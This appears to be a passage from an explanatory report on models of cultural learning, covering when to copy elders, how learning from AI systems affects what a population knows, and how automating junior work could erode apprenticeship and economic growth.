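| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Suppose s is 0.9, u is 0.05, and 400 of 1,000 juveniles learn the right behaviour. If 90 per cent of those 400 survive and 81 per cent of the other 600 do, 360 survivors are right and 486 are wrong. This raises the share who are right from 40 to 42.6 per cent, but the chance of a change lowers the average to 40.4 per cent. If 600 had learned the right behaviour, the two effects together would have lowered the share from 60 to 59.4 per cent. Filtering achieves less when most people are already right, because there are fewer errors to remove.

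Filtering can also raise knowledge across the population. Deffner and McElreath compared two populations in which individual learners found the right behaviour only half the time. When correct behaviour affected only fertility, 38 per cent of the population copied on average, and the share behaving correctly never exceeded what individual learners could achieve. When it affected survival, 98 per cent copied, and during long calm periods the share rose until everyone behaved correctly. However, that population recovered more slowly after a change, as populations of mostly copiers do in Rogers's model.

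Even so, when Deffner and McElreath simulated a changing environment with perfect copying, no conditions clearly favoured a preference for copying older people. In a stable world where mistakes are deadly, nearly everyone is right, so the age of the person copied makes no difference. A slight preference for older people did evolve in another version, where people migrated between four habitats that each required different behaviour.

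The result changed when 30 per cent of attempts to copy correct behaviour failed. Fewer juveniles were right, so filtering had more errors to remove, and large shares of the population came to prefer older models. This suggests that veterans are most worth seeking out for skills that are hard to copy, including much tacit knowledge, since younger people usually have the easily copied knowledge too.

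A preference for copying younger adults evolved when the environment changed often, but not so fast that most individuals did better by learning alone. Younger adults had learned more recently, so they were more likely to have learned since the last change. Copying them was a compromise between relying on old knowledge and starting from scratch.

These results assume that adults never update what they know. Deffner and McElreath also ran simulations in which adults could keep learning, though less often as they aged. When the probability of learning fell steeply with age, the results hardly changed. As older adults learned more often, more of the population copied others, and learners more often chose older models. But even when adults of every age learned in each period, a strong preference for older models appeared only in moderately stable environments with strong effects on survival.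 Continuing education may therefore stop older people from falling behind without making them better guides than younger people.

The model leaves out a simpler reason to learn from older people. Deffner and McElreath note that many skills take years of practice, so older people may have mastered them even if no filtering has occurred. That advantage depends on people continuing to practise.

### How far promotion resembles survival

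Careers also filter people, though usually less drastically. Deffner and McElreath's condition can be adapted to careers by defining s as the promotion rate of people whose methods are wrong divided by the rate for people whose methods are right. The chance of change, u, is then measured over the whole interval between promotions. A chance of 2 per cent a year becomes nearly 10 per cent over five years.

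Suppose that every five years a firm promotes 30 per cent of the people whose methods are right and 15 per cent of the others. Then s is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.8, so seniors are more likely than new recruits to have the right methods unless more than about four-fifths of the recruits have learned them. If the firm promotes 30 per cent and 28 per cent, the threshold falls below zero and seniors are on average worse guides than new recruits. These rates are illustrative, but they show that seniority is good evidence of knowledge only if promotion depends strongly on having the right methods.

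Promotion differs from survival in several ways that weaken the comparison. In the model, wrong behaviour lowers survival whether or not anyone notices it. Managers can promote people only for what they see, which may be confidence or skill at winning clients. A firm also has posts to fill, so it will promote somebody even when everyone's methods have failed. People also leave by choice, and if the most capable staff go to better-paid jobs elsewhere, s rises above 1 and, among those who stay, the more senior are worse guides, even in a stable world.

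Promotion rewards recent results, so just after a change the newly promoted may be the people best suited to conditions that have ended. Parents face the same difficulty in Ram and colleagues' model when the environment switches every generation.

The filter is probably strongest in work where mistakes show quickly and end careers, and weakest where results take years to appear. AI could weaken it further. If juniors hand in work that AI largely produced, it is harder to judge their own skill from that work, and skilled and unskilled juniors are promoted at more similar rates. Seniors promoted before that happened would then be better evidence of what people learn from experience than seniors promoted afterwards.

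### When a group can afford teachers

The models so far assume that there are always older people to copy and that passing on knowledge takes none of their time. Goto and Plotkin (2026), in *When to retire*, modelled elders who stop working and having children in order to teach young people unrelated to them. Hunters in the model are either amateurs or experts. Amateurs become experts by teaching themselves or by learning from teachers, and experts gradually lose their skill. Teachers do not hunt, so the group has to share its catch with them. The catch per head is:

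F = (1 − τ)(h₀ + h₁(η + ντn)) / (1 + η + ντn)

The group has n members, and τ is the share who teach. Amateurs catch h₀ and experts catch h₁. η measures how easily hunters learn alone, and ν measures how effective each teacher is. The factor 1 − τ accounts for the labour the group gives up to teaching, and the rest of the formula is the average catch of those still hunting.

Suppose that experts catch three times as much as amateurs, nobody can become an expert alone, and ν is 0.01. Making a fifth of the members teachers then lowers the catch per head by 14 per cent in a group of 20 but raises it by 26 per cent in a group of 200. The larger group benefits because how fast a hunter learns depends on the number of teachers (40 instead of 4), not on the number of hunters per teacher.

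Goto and Plotkin found that this kind of teaching can evolve without any kinship between teachers and learners, but only in populations above a threshold size. That threshold is higher than the size at which teaching first benefits the group. In many conditions, evolution produces fewer teachers than would maximise the catch per head. Teaching usually cannot emerge through small steps, because a minority that retires its hunters only slightly earlier than everyone else generally cannot displace the majority. A large enough group has to adopt a distinctly different custom all at once, which happens more easily through culture than through genetic change.

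The advantage of size depends on the assumption that teachers can help any number of learners without helping each one less. This is plausible for lectures and written instructions, but less so for tacit knowledge, because a surgeon supervising one trainee's operation cannot supervise another's at the same time. For such skills, a large profession would gain less from its size than the formula implies.

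### Copying actions and copying understanding

The best person to copy also depends on what the learner needs to know. McElreath and Strimling contrast navigating by the stars with knowing where to hunt and fish. Star navigation probably stays useful for a very long time, so parents can be good teachers of it. Knowledge of hunting grounds can go out of date quickly as prey move or people deplete them, so it is better learned from a wider circle that includes people who have found animals recently.

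Learners can also take different things from the same person. *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms* (Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2023) compares copying an action exactly with copying its goal or learning how the world works. An apprentice baker can memorise a recipe, or learn that yeast needs warmth and sugar and that a strong rise makes softer bread. An apprentice who understands this can use honey when the sugar runs out and adjust the baking at high altitude.

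In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model, people choose between two actions, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. In each generation, a shock may occur, and it may swap the two outcomes. Learning alone and copying with understanding both reduce the payoff, but simply copying an action does not. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman simulated populations of 120 for 5,000 generations and averaged the results over the second half.

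When learning alone subtracted 0.4 and copying with understanding subtracted between 0.1 and 0.3, more frequent shocks almost eliminated the people who copied actions. Individual learners and people who copied with understanding both became more common. Even when copying with understanding subtracted 0.3, copiers of one kind or the other remained numerous at every rate of change, whereas in Rogers's model fast change drives out copying altogether. Elders can therefore stay useful in a fast-changing world if they pass on why their methods work. However, hardly anyone copied with understanding when understanding was harder to acquire than the answer itself.

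Understanding protects learners from changes that happen after their teacher has learned, but not from a teacher who was already wrong. Suppose a baker copied a recipe blindly, and the bread has been dense ever since the local flour changed. An apprentice who takes dense bread as the goal will keep producing it even if the flour changes again. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman therefore conclude that cultural learning still needs some individual learners, who can find out which goals are worth pursuing.

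*Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) further supports passing on general knowledge. In its simulations, individuals try to invent new items by combining existing ones. The young inherit a sense of which objects serve similar purposes, but no items or recipes. Populations that used this knowledge and also copied successful individuals discovered roughly twice as many items as populations that only copied.

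Yaman and colleagues also gave a similar task to 1,243 people. Some saw pictures of real objects, such as a stone or a branch, while others saw abstract symbols. Those who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from other participants. General knowledge helped people invent, but they had brought it from everyday life, so the experiment did not test whether a mentor can teach it.

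Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's result is limited for replaced expertise because the shocks in their model change which action works but never which outcome is worth having. An accountant who understands the purpose of a tax rule can adapt when the rule changes. But that understanding won't restore the fee for preparing a return once AI does it for almost nothing, because clients no longer pay much for that outcome. It could still help the accountant notice that the AI's return is wrong, a benefit the model does not include.

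## Models in which people learn from AI

The people in these models learn alone or from one another, but many people now also learn from AI systems, whose knowledge came mostly from human writing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these systems to print and internet search, which also give people access to information that others have created. On that view, asking an AI is an easy way to copy a very large number of people at once. Easy copying left the population in Rogers's model no better off, and researchers have since tested whether the same is true when people copy an AI.

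### An AI that matches the human average

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, published in a Royal Society journal in 2026, Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Ilia Sucholutsky added an AI to Rogers's model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world with a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. People who know the right behaviour have a 93 per cent chance of surviving to the next step, and everyone else has an 85 per cent chance. Learning on one's own works about 63 per cent of the time, after a penalty the model applies to it. People can also copy a random person or ask the AI, neither of which carries a penalty. At the end of each step the AI adjusts to the population's average, so it is right as often as people are.

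In the long run about 58 per cent of the population knew the right behaviour, the same share as when everyone had to learn alone. An AI like this is always available, but is otherwise no better a source than a random person. As with ordinary copying in Rogers's model, more people turn to it until asking it is no better than learning alone. The result was the same when other people were made harder or less reliable to copy, which makes the AI more attractive by comparison.

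Collins and colleagues then looked for ways to make the AI useful. Switching it off whenever people could expect to do better by learning alone greatly reduced their reliance on it but did not raise the average. At equilibrium, learning alone and learning from the AI are already about equally good, so steering people between them gains little. This is discouraging for workplace policies that only restrict when staff may use AI.

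Letting people override the AI did help. These critical learners try the AI's answer first and override it if it fails. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, a critical learner is right about 85 per cent of the time, and the AI then improves because it tracks a better-informed population. The benefit appeared at every rate of change that Collins and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 0.5, but was smaller when the world changed very fast. It depends on people being able to tell when an answer has failed.

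How often the AI updated mattered less. With people checking its answers, more frequent updates brought little benefit beyond a certain point, though very rare updates did harm, especially in a fast-changing world. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI that pools people's knowledge. They find that if it updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning. The two models differ in many ways, but the checking in Collins and colleagues' simulations may explain why rapid updating was harmless there. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also found that AI systems trained on local or specialist data improved learning in every environment they studied, and that replacing them with a single general system made learning worse in at least one respect.

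In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) gave the population three AI systems. One learned from people who had just learned alone, one from people who had just copied, and one from everyone. When people chose among their options at random, 57.8 per cent ended up with the right behaviour. When a program tracked how well every source was doing and sent each learner to the best one available, the figure rose to 92.6 per cent, even though learners could copy only their ten nearest neighbours and one AI was always out of reach. This approach requires somebody to know which sources are currently right, and in a real profession the judgement needed for that may already be scarce.

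### When asking AI weakens people's own learning

In the simulations described so far, people can always go back to learning alone. Collins and colleagues also tested what happens if relying on AI erodes that ability. Each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of learning successfully alone fell by a tenth of its current value, so seven requests would lower it from 63 to 30 per cent.

If people could copy only the AI, the population settled at a lower level than critical learners had reached without this harm. When people could also copy one another, though this carried a larger penalty, they gradually turned to human sources and the level stayed high. A population that had already sunk to the lower level recovered after the AI was phased out.

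Individuals in this model never regain lost ability, so the recovery presumably came from newcomers, who start with their ability intact. A profession could recover in the same way only if its newcomers could still learn the work. That is doubtful for tacit knowledge, which they would need to learn from older colleagues whose skills had faded. However, the loss of a tenth per request is an assumption, and real people can regain some skill through practice.

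### What successive AI models remember

Developers train real AI systems on text, some of which earlier AI models wrote, so these systems do not simply adjust to a population's average. Le describes a series of models in which each version learns partly from fresh human text and partly from the previous version's output.

Let f be the chance that the fresh text supplies a given fact, g the chance that a fact survives copying from the previous version's text, and u the chance that the fact changes between versions. A new version holds the fact if the fresh text supplies it. Otherwise it holds the fact only if the previous version did, the copy was faithful and the fact is still true. In the long run, the share of facts that the line holds correctly is:

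q = f / (1 − (1 − f)g(1 − u))

When copying is perfect (g = 1), this becomes the earlier expression for the share of Rogers's population that behaves correctly, except that fresh text takes the place of individual learners.

| Chance that fresh text supplies a fact (f) | g = 1, u = 0.02 | g = 1, u = 0.2 | g = 0.9, u = 0.02 | g = 0.9, u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 36% | 48% | 28% |
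| 0.3 | 96% | 68% | 78% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 83% | 89% | 78% |

When there is little fresh text, a small loss in copying does great damage even if the world hardly changes. Le saw such losses in simple word-prediction models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve versions, each trained only on the previous version's output, four-fifths of the rarer words had disappeared from the training text. When 30 per cent of each version's training text was fresh, three-quarters of the rarer words remained.

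To see what happens when facts change, Le invented 2,000 people who each lived in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned 200 of them hundreds of times and 1,000 of them about once. Le trained a small language model on this text for ten generations and tested its answers about where everyone lived. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u. In some lines, each generation started from the same general-purpose model, while in others it continued from the previous generation's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The table shows the average over the later generations when 30 per cent of the text was fresh, with the share of outdated answers in brackets.

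| Chance that each fact changes (u) | Restarted each time | Continued from previous weights | Restarted, all text fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% correct (0% outdated) | 65% correct (0% outdated) | 55% correct |
| 0.1 | 18% correct (3% outdated) | 50% correct (8% outdated) | 53% correct |
| 0.2 | 15% correct (5% outdated) | 40% correct (14% outdated) | 52% correct |
| 0.4 | 12% correct (8% outdated) | 28% correct (21% outdated) | 53% correct |

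The models that kept their weights resemble long-serving professionals in that they were the most accurate when no facts changed but gave the most outdated answers when many did. Once a tenth of the facts changed between versions, a model trained from scratch on current text was slightly more accurate. But even at the fastest rate of change, the models that kept their weights were more accurate than those trained from scratch on the same mixture of text.

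Le estimated f and g in the unchanging world and used them to predict accuracy in the changing ones. For the models that restarted, the predictions were within about 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on average, except for the 200 most-mentioned people. The formula was a poor fit for the models that kept their weights, because fresh text could overwrite old facts directly.

Changing the subject matter had a different effect from changing the facts. Le also trained models on research abstracts from 2023 to 2026, replacing the whole set with later abstracts at every generation. The replacement made little difference to how well the models handled rare words. As in medicine, new text mostly added information without making the old information false. The percentages are not forecasts for commercial systems, because Le's largest model was tiny by current standards and commercial systems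 can also look facts up.

### Who must keep finding things out

Someone has to write the new text that AI trains on, so Le models people who either find out a fact themselves, which uses up a fraction c of the answer's value, or ask the current AI, which uses up none. They write down what they believe, and the next AI trains on it. People drift towards whichever choice leaves them better off, until the AI is right with probability 1 − c and the two choices are equally good. If c is 0.2, the AI ends up right 80 per cent of the time when people use it, whatever its design.

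With perfect copying, the share of people who must keep finding things out for themselves is:

h = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)(1 − s))

Here, s is the share of training text that comes directly from AI. If c is 0.2, u is 0.1 and people write all the text (s = 0), h is 44 per cent, as in Rogers's model. If AI writes half the text (s = 0.5), h rises to 89 per cent. Once AI writes more than about 56 per cent of the text, it is no longer worth asking the AI.

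Some people must keep finding things out even in a world that never changes, because copying loses facts. If 90 per cent of facts survive each copy, the share of people who find things out is 29 per cent when c is 0.2 and people write all the text.

When finding things out is equally hard for everyone, AI leaves the population no better off. Le also let this difficulty vary between people, from 0 to 0.6, with AI writing 30 per cent of the text. The mean payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. The gains went to the people who had the most difficulty finding things out, and those who kept doing so themselves gained nothing.

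In a profession, mostly experienced people would still find things out for themselves, and trainees would benefit most from asking AI. Le treats the effort each person needs to find things out as fixed. If that effort falls only with practice, trainees who always ask AI will never learn to find things out easily, and the supply of fresh knowledge will shrink as their seniors retire.

Checking raises the mean payoff in this model too. Suppose checking the AI's answer lowers a person's payoff by k, and people who find the answer wrong work out the right one themselves. When c is 0.2, checking is worthwhile as long as k is below c(1 − c), or 0.16. If k is 0.05 and u is 0.02, some people check, others accept the AI's answer unchecked, and the mean payoff is about 0.94 instead of 0.8. This qualifies the earlier result that people stop checking in calm periods. Some do stop, but the errors they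 pass on make the AI less accurate until checking is worthwhile again. This correction works smoothly in the model because anyone can resume checking with the same k. In a profession where unused skills fade, errors could accumulate for years before enough people were able to catch them.

In other models, AI can leave people worse off. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) studies how AI models deteriorate when they are trained on the output of earlier ones. Each person gains by using AI, but widespread use degrades it, and welfare can fall below what it was before AI existed. The outcome depends on how badly the AI deteriorates and how much reason people have to do the task without it.

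In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), the danger comes from accurate advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains the argument with a doctor working through a difficult diagnosis. The doctor's effort helps the patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge. An AI that supplies the diagnosis removes the reason for that effort, so the addition to general knowledge is lost too. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, the stock of general knowledge settles at λe/δ, where e is people's effort, λ is how much each unit of effort adds, and δ is the share of knowledge lost each period. Halving effort halves the stock. A smaller stock can make further effort less rewarding, so general knowledge may collapse altogether. Past some point, more accurate advice therefore makes society worse off.

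That result requires people to cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how sharply they do. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private channels. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its conclusions about stability. Older people who learned before AI could keep adding general knowledge, although this would only postpone the problem if they trained no successors.

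### When AI makes its own discoveries

The results so far mostly assume that AI gets its knowledge from people. Kallel and El Louadi criticise Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar for assuming that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption had already proved false in mathematics by the spring of 2026, when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the two new results that Gowers described. The program had learned its mathematics from people, but it could not have copied either result from them.

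AI can learn on its own most easily where it can test its own attempts, such as by running code or playing a game against itself. An AI that advises someone on how to handle a difficult client cannot test its advice this way and still depends heavily on what people have written.

Collins and colleagues simulated an AI that could learn about the world directly. When it learned with few resources and usually succeeded, the population knew much more, whether or not people checked its answers. When it learned with few resources but often reached wrong conclusions, the population did worse unless people checked, because such an AI can replace correct answers with wrong ones. For example, suppose an AI re-examined half its answers before each release and got 70 per cent of those right. If nobody else supplied fresh knowledge, it would be right only 67 per cent of the time, even at a u of 0.02.

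A small addition to Le's model shows what happens when the AI's discoveries are always right. Suppose that whenever human text doesn't supply the current answer, the AI finds it on its own with probability r before its next release. In the table, c is 0.2, u is 0.1, copying is perfect and people write all the text.

| Chance that the AI finds the answer itself (r) | People who find out for themselves | AI answers correct when used | Mean payoff |
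|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 7% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 84% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |

Until r reaches 0.44, a better AI replaces human learners without making anyone better off. Beyond that point, everyone gains and Rogers's paradox disappears, but no one has a personal incentive to find anything out alone. Even an AI that always discovers the answer is wrong 10% of the time in this example, because the world can change after the AI is released.

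People could still check the AI, but they would have less reason to as it became more accurate. If the AI is right with probability a, a check is worth making only if it costs less than (1 − a)(1 − c). With c = 0.2, that limit is 0.08 when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.008 when it is right 99 per cent of the time. This calculation includes only the benefit to the person checking, so if a rare error would harm many others, somebody has to pay people to check and to stay able to find the answer without AI.

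An AI's discovery can become part of human expertise only if people can learn it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people who earned points by making ten moves through a network. People who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points. Those who accepted three early losses of 50 points each could reach moves worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650 in total. A simple learning program discovered this strategy after about five minutes of practice on 1,000 networks, but only one of the 600 people in groups without machines did.

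Brinkmann and colleagues arranged participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to watch, and then tried the task themselves. All 15 populations with machines learned the winning strategy, and nine kept it through the fifth generation, although machines had played only in the first. In each generation, about 30 to 50 per cent of the people in these populations could describe the strategy in writing, which shows that they had done more than copy moves.

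The other six populations lost the strategy, although it was still the best one available. The average lead over all-human populations also shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation after the machines to about 229 in the last. Once the machines were gone, the strategy could be passed on only by people copying other people, which they do imperfectly.

The conditions were also favourable, because players could see who had scored best, and 87 per cent chose to learn from that person or machine. Few professions have such clear scores. In pilot tests, strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves proved too hard for people to learn and pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can but has not yet given biologists new intuitions, whereas AI did give them to Go players. When people can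 use a discovery but not learn it, they depend on the AI for as long as they need the answer.

### When AI speeds up change itself

In these models, the rate of change is an external input. Collins and colleagues note that AI may alter this rate, but they leave the consequences to future work.

AI is likely to speed up cultural change. Ideas and habits once spread only as fast as people could invent them, pass them on and choose among them. AI can produce and test far more versions of a message, product or practice, and spread the successful ones more quickly. Some will succeed by exploiting people's biases. Societies have usually had time to learn which new things harm them, as people slowly did with mass spam email and addictive social media. Faster change would shorten that time, and could end long-settled practices before anyone understood what they had been preventing. Speed alone would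 be enough to create this danger, even if AI had no bad aims.

If AI raised u from 0.02 to 0.1 in Le's model, with c at 0.2 and people writing all the text, the share of people who must find things out for themselves would rise from 8 to 44 per cent. The model assumes that people change how they learn as soon as it benefits them. But surgeons and engineers need years of training, so a profession that had let its numbers fall would be short of them when it needed more. An AI that makes its own discoveries might keep pace with the change, but people would then find it harder to judge whether it had.

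This argument is a forecast about mechanisms, and nobody has measured how much AI has raised u in any profession. Some evidence goes against it. Le found that an AI that always gives the most common answer in its training text is slow to drop old answers. In one simulation, the share of fresh knowledge needed to support this AI was 32 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an AI that gave answers in proportion to how often they appeared.

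AI may also reduce the variety that new methods come from. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) assumes, based on earlier experiments, that people who learn with AI do better on average but differ less from one another. For example, suppose learners' results follow a bell curve, with an average 10 points below their teacher's and a standard deviation of 5. About 23 in 1,000 learners would equal or surpass the teacher. If AI raises the average to 8 points below the teacher's but cuts the standard deviation to 3, only about 4 in 1,000 would equal or surpass the teacher. AI could therefore make the world change faster while leaving fewer people able to devise a response.

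When people learn from AI, change may also become harder to predict. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that the systems researchers use to measure a culture now also influence it, so forecasts of the culture's future get worse as measurements of its present state become more precise. If so, a firm deciding what to teach a trainee at the start of a thirty-year career could rely less on how quickly skills became outdated in the past.

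## Economic models of apprenticeship when AI does the junior work

Teaching takes up experienced people's time, and somebody has to compensate them for it. In Goto and Plotkin's model, the whole group does this by sharing its catch with the teachers. In most professions, the trainees do it by doing routine work for less than it is worth. Economists have begun to model what happens to this arrangement when AI can do the routine work.

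### How novices pay for their training

A novice usually has little money to pay for training and can't reliably promise to pay later, because a trained person can leave. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, told the school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, that a master chef can still profit by teaching slowly. The novice might be able to learn everything in a year or two, but the chef spreads the teaching over ten years and has a cheap worker throughout.

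In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) derive the best contract for a master whose apprentice can leave at any time. Under this contract, the apprentice earns little or nothing and works harder than is efficient. Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo (2021) add a limit on how fast people can learn, so a long apprenticeship need not result entirely from the master deliberately delaying the training.

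The economist Gary Becker identified a related problem for employers. A firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the trained worker to a rival, so it has reason to teach too little. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how law firms have got round this. They can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, or at least $800,000 for a 2,000-hour year, so they recover the cost of training before the associate leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income, but rivals can still poach anyone it trains.

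Garicano also describes a "supervision threshold", the skill level above which people can direct AI and catch its errors. People below it compete with AI. Juniors used to bring in money for the firm before they reached this threshold, but now they may bring in little until they do, and the threshold rises as AI improves.

### Learning from experts through routine work

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, put this bargain into a model of a whole economy in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026). The September 2025 version estimates how much AI could reduce economic growth. The June 2026 version uses a substantially different model, and its main text no longer contains those estimates.

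In the 2025 version, people spend one period of their lives as novices and the next as experts. Each expert needs routine tasks done and can give them to novices or machines. With each task, a novice meets another randomly chosen expert, whose skill they can absorb. Before becoming an expert, the novice also has one idea of their own, then keeps the best skill they have seen or invented.

Let L be the number of tasks each novice does, and let ν measure how good people are at inventing. Society's stock of tacit knowledge, k, then changes from one generation to the next as follows:

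k′ = (L + ν)^θ × k

The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, quadrupling L + ν doubles the next generation's knowledge.

Firms choose L, the number of tasks they give novices, by comparing novices with machines. When novices are so eager to learn that they work for nothing, L equals ρ/c, where ρ is the price of having a machine do a task and c measures how quickly the burden of supervision grows as novices take on more tasks. Cheaper machines therefore mean fewer tasks for novices. In one of Ide's illustrations, with c = 1, θ = 0.5 and ν = 0, knowledge grows by about 10 per cent a generation at a machine price of 1.2 and by about 2 per cent at 1.05, but shrinks by at least 13 per cent at 0.75. The decline reinforces itself because novices have less to gain from less skilled experts, so they ask for higher wages, and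 firms respond by using more machines.

Each firm in this model acts sensibly, but together they automate too much. Novices would pay an expert to use them instead of a machine, but wages cannot fall below zero, and lenders will not accept tacit knowledge as security for a loan because they cannot repossess it. Good experts also cannot charge novices more to work with them, because novices cannot tell in advance which experts are good. Part of the benefit of training a novice goes to people who have not yet started work, because the novice will later teach them. Ehn and Laland found a similar problem in their model of toolmaking, where learners stopped refining a tool once it was good enough for themselves.

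### How much growth could fall

To turn the formula into annual growth, Ide assumes that a generation lasts 20 years and that machines take over a share a of the tasks novices used to do. Annual growth is then:

((1 − a)L + ν)^(θ/20) − 1

In the model, growth before AI is 2 per cent a year, the American average over the past 150 years, and θ is 0.5. The spread of existing knowledge accounts for 65 per cent of growth and new ideas for the rest. These settings imply that L is about 0.93 and ν about 1.28.

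| Share of entry-level tasks automated | L + ν after automation | Growth in knowledge per generation | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.21 | 49% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 2.16 | 47% | 1.95% |
| 30% | 1.93 | 39% | 1.65% |
| 100% | 1.28 | 13% | 0.61% |

Automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 per cent lowers it by about 0.35 points. Even if machines did every entry-level task, growth would continue at 0.6 per cent because novices would still have ideas.

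The 5 per cent case follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI could do about a fifth of tasks and that automating about a quarter of those would be profitable. The 30 per cent case follows Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated that AI could do 60 per cent of tasks and that half of those would be worth automating. Both cases rest on studies from 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that neither share is a safe upper limit.

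Automation also raises output immediately, so the loss takes time to appear. In Ide's 30 per cent case, output rises by 7 per cent in 2035, but that gain is gone by 2055. By 2100 output is 14 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, though output per person would still be about three times its 2035 level. If new junior roles appeared after 20 years, growth would return to 2 per cent, but one generation's missed training would already have cancelled out the 7 per cent gain.

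These numbers depend heavily on the parameter values. Setting θ to 0.28, a value from another study, reduces the loss in the 30 per cent case from 0.35 points to 0.10. If the spread of knowledge accounts for 80 per cent of growth rather than 65 per cent, the loss rises to 0.54 points. The 65 per cent figure is weakly supported. Ide took the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth comes from technology spreading between countries, then doubled it on the assumption that spread within a country matters as much. Neither estimate measures what juniors learn from seniors at work.

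The calculation also leaves out horizontal transmission, in which novices learn from one another, and treats every routine task as equally instructive. If AI took over only the tasks that teach nothing, such as reformatting slides, growth might not fall. Ide found no systematic evidence on which kind of task AI is more likely to take over, and presents the figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

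### Slower growth with as many junior jobs

In the June 2026 version, each novice works for one expert and ends up with exactly that expert's skill. Novices can now see who is good, and they accept lower pay to work for better people. A project consists of N tasks, of which machines do I, so every expert who runs a project hires N − I novices. In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of:

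(N − I)^θ

Suppose there are 120 novices and 120 experts, and each project needs one expert and four novices. The novices all work for the best 30 experts, and the other 90 experts train nobody. If AI takes over one novice's tasks on each project, each project needs only three novices. The best 30 experts now train 90 novices, and the remaining 30 go to the next ten experts. Every novice still has a job, but a quarter have a worse teacher than before.

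With θ at 0.5, the best quarter of experts are all at least twice as skilled as the least skilled expert, and the best third are all at least 1.73 times as skilled. The growth factor therefore falls from 2 to 1.73 per generation, even though no junior jobs are lost. Output still rises at first, because machines do the automated tasks better and ten more experts are running projects.

The most sought-after experts would have many more applicants than places even if they paid novices nothing. Because novices cannot pay for a place, when these experts replace a novice with a machine, they ignore most of what the novice would have gained. Ide shows that automation lowers total welfare when the weight given to future generations' income is above a single cut-off.

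AI could also save experts time and let them run more projects. In the example, where each project needs three novices instead of four, growth would rise if each expert could run over a third more projects than before. Ide judges that the early evidence fits displacement better, perhaps because AI has saved only limited time so far or because one person can supervise only so much. Technology that creates new tasks for novices raises growth even if it saves experts no time, because each of the best experts then takes on more novices.

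Employment figures may therefore not show the damage, because they count junior jobs but not who trains whom. Ide cites press reports of graduates joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them, but nobody has yet traced the effect on their skills. The model probably overstates the harm from a second-best teacher, since real trainees can change firms and learn from several people. It also assumes that a novice learns as much in a group of four as in a group of three. In hands-on work such as surgery, novices may learn more from each hour with the expert when the group is smaller.

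### When experts rely on AI assistants

The September 2025 version also includes AI that helps experts with their own work. An expert can pay a fee to work at the AI's level of skill, and does so whenever the improvement is worth more than the fee. If the economy stops passing on tacit knowledge, output then settles at the AI's level instead of falling to the lowest level of human skill.

The assistant can soften the collapse, but it can also cause it. Its reasoning is opaque, so a novice working beside an expert who uses it learns only to ask the AI. Novices who expect to have the same help later also have less reason to accept low wages now, so they ask for more, and firms give more of the routine work to machines. With the numbers from Ide's illustrations and a machine price of 1.2, the assistant roughly doubles the stock of knowledge an economy must start with to keep growing, from 2.04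 to 4.05, so an economy that starts with 3 would grow without the assistant but stagnate with it.

This harm would disappear if the assistant could explain its reasoning well enough for people to learn it. The first generation of experts would consult the assistant and then teach their novices what they learned. Ide notes that providers have an incentive to prevent this, because customers who learn the skill stop paying for the assistant. An AI that kept improving faster than human knowledge would have could also leave everyone better off, no matter how little people learned. The worst outcome comes from an AI that improves quickly at first, displaces human learning, and then slows down.

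### Why the threshold is Euler's number

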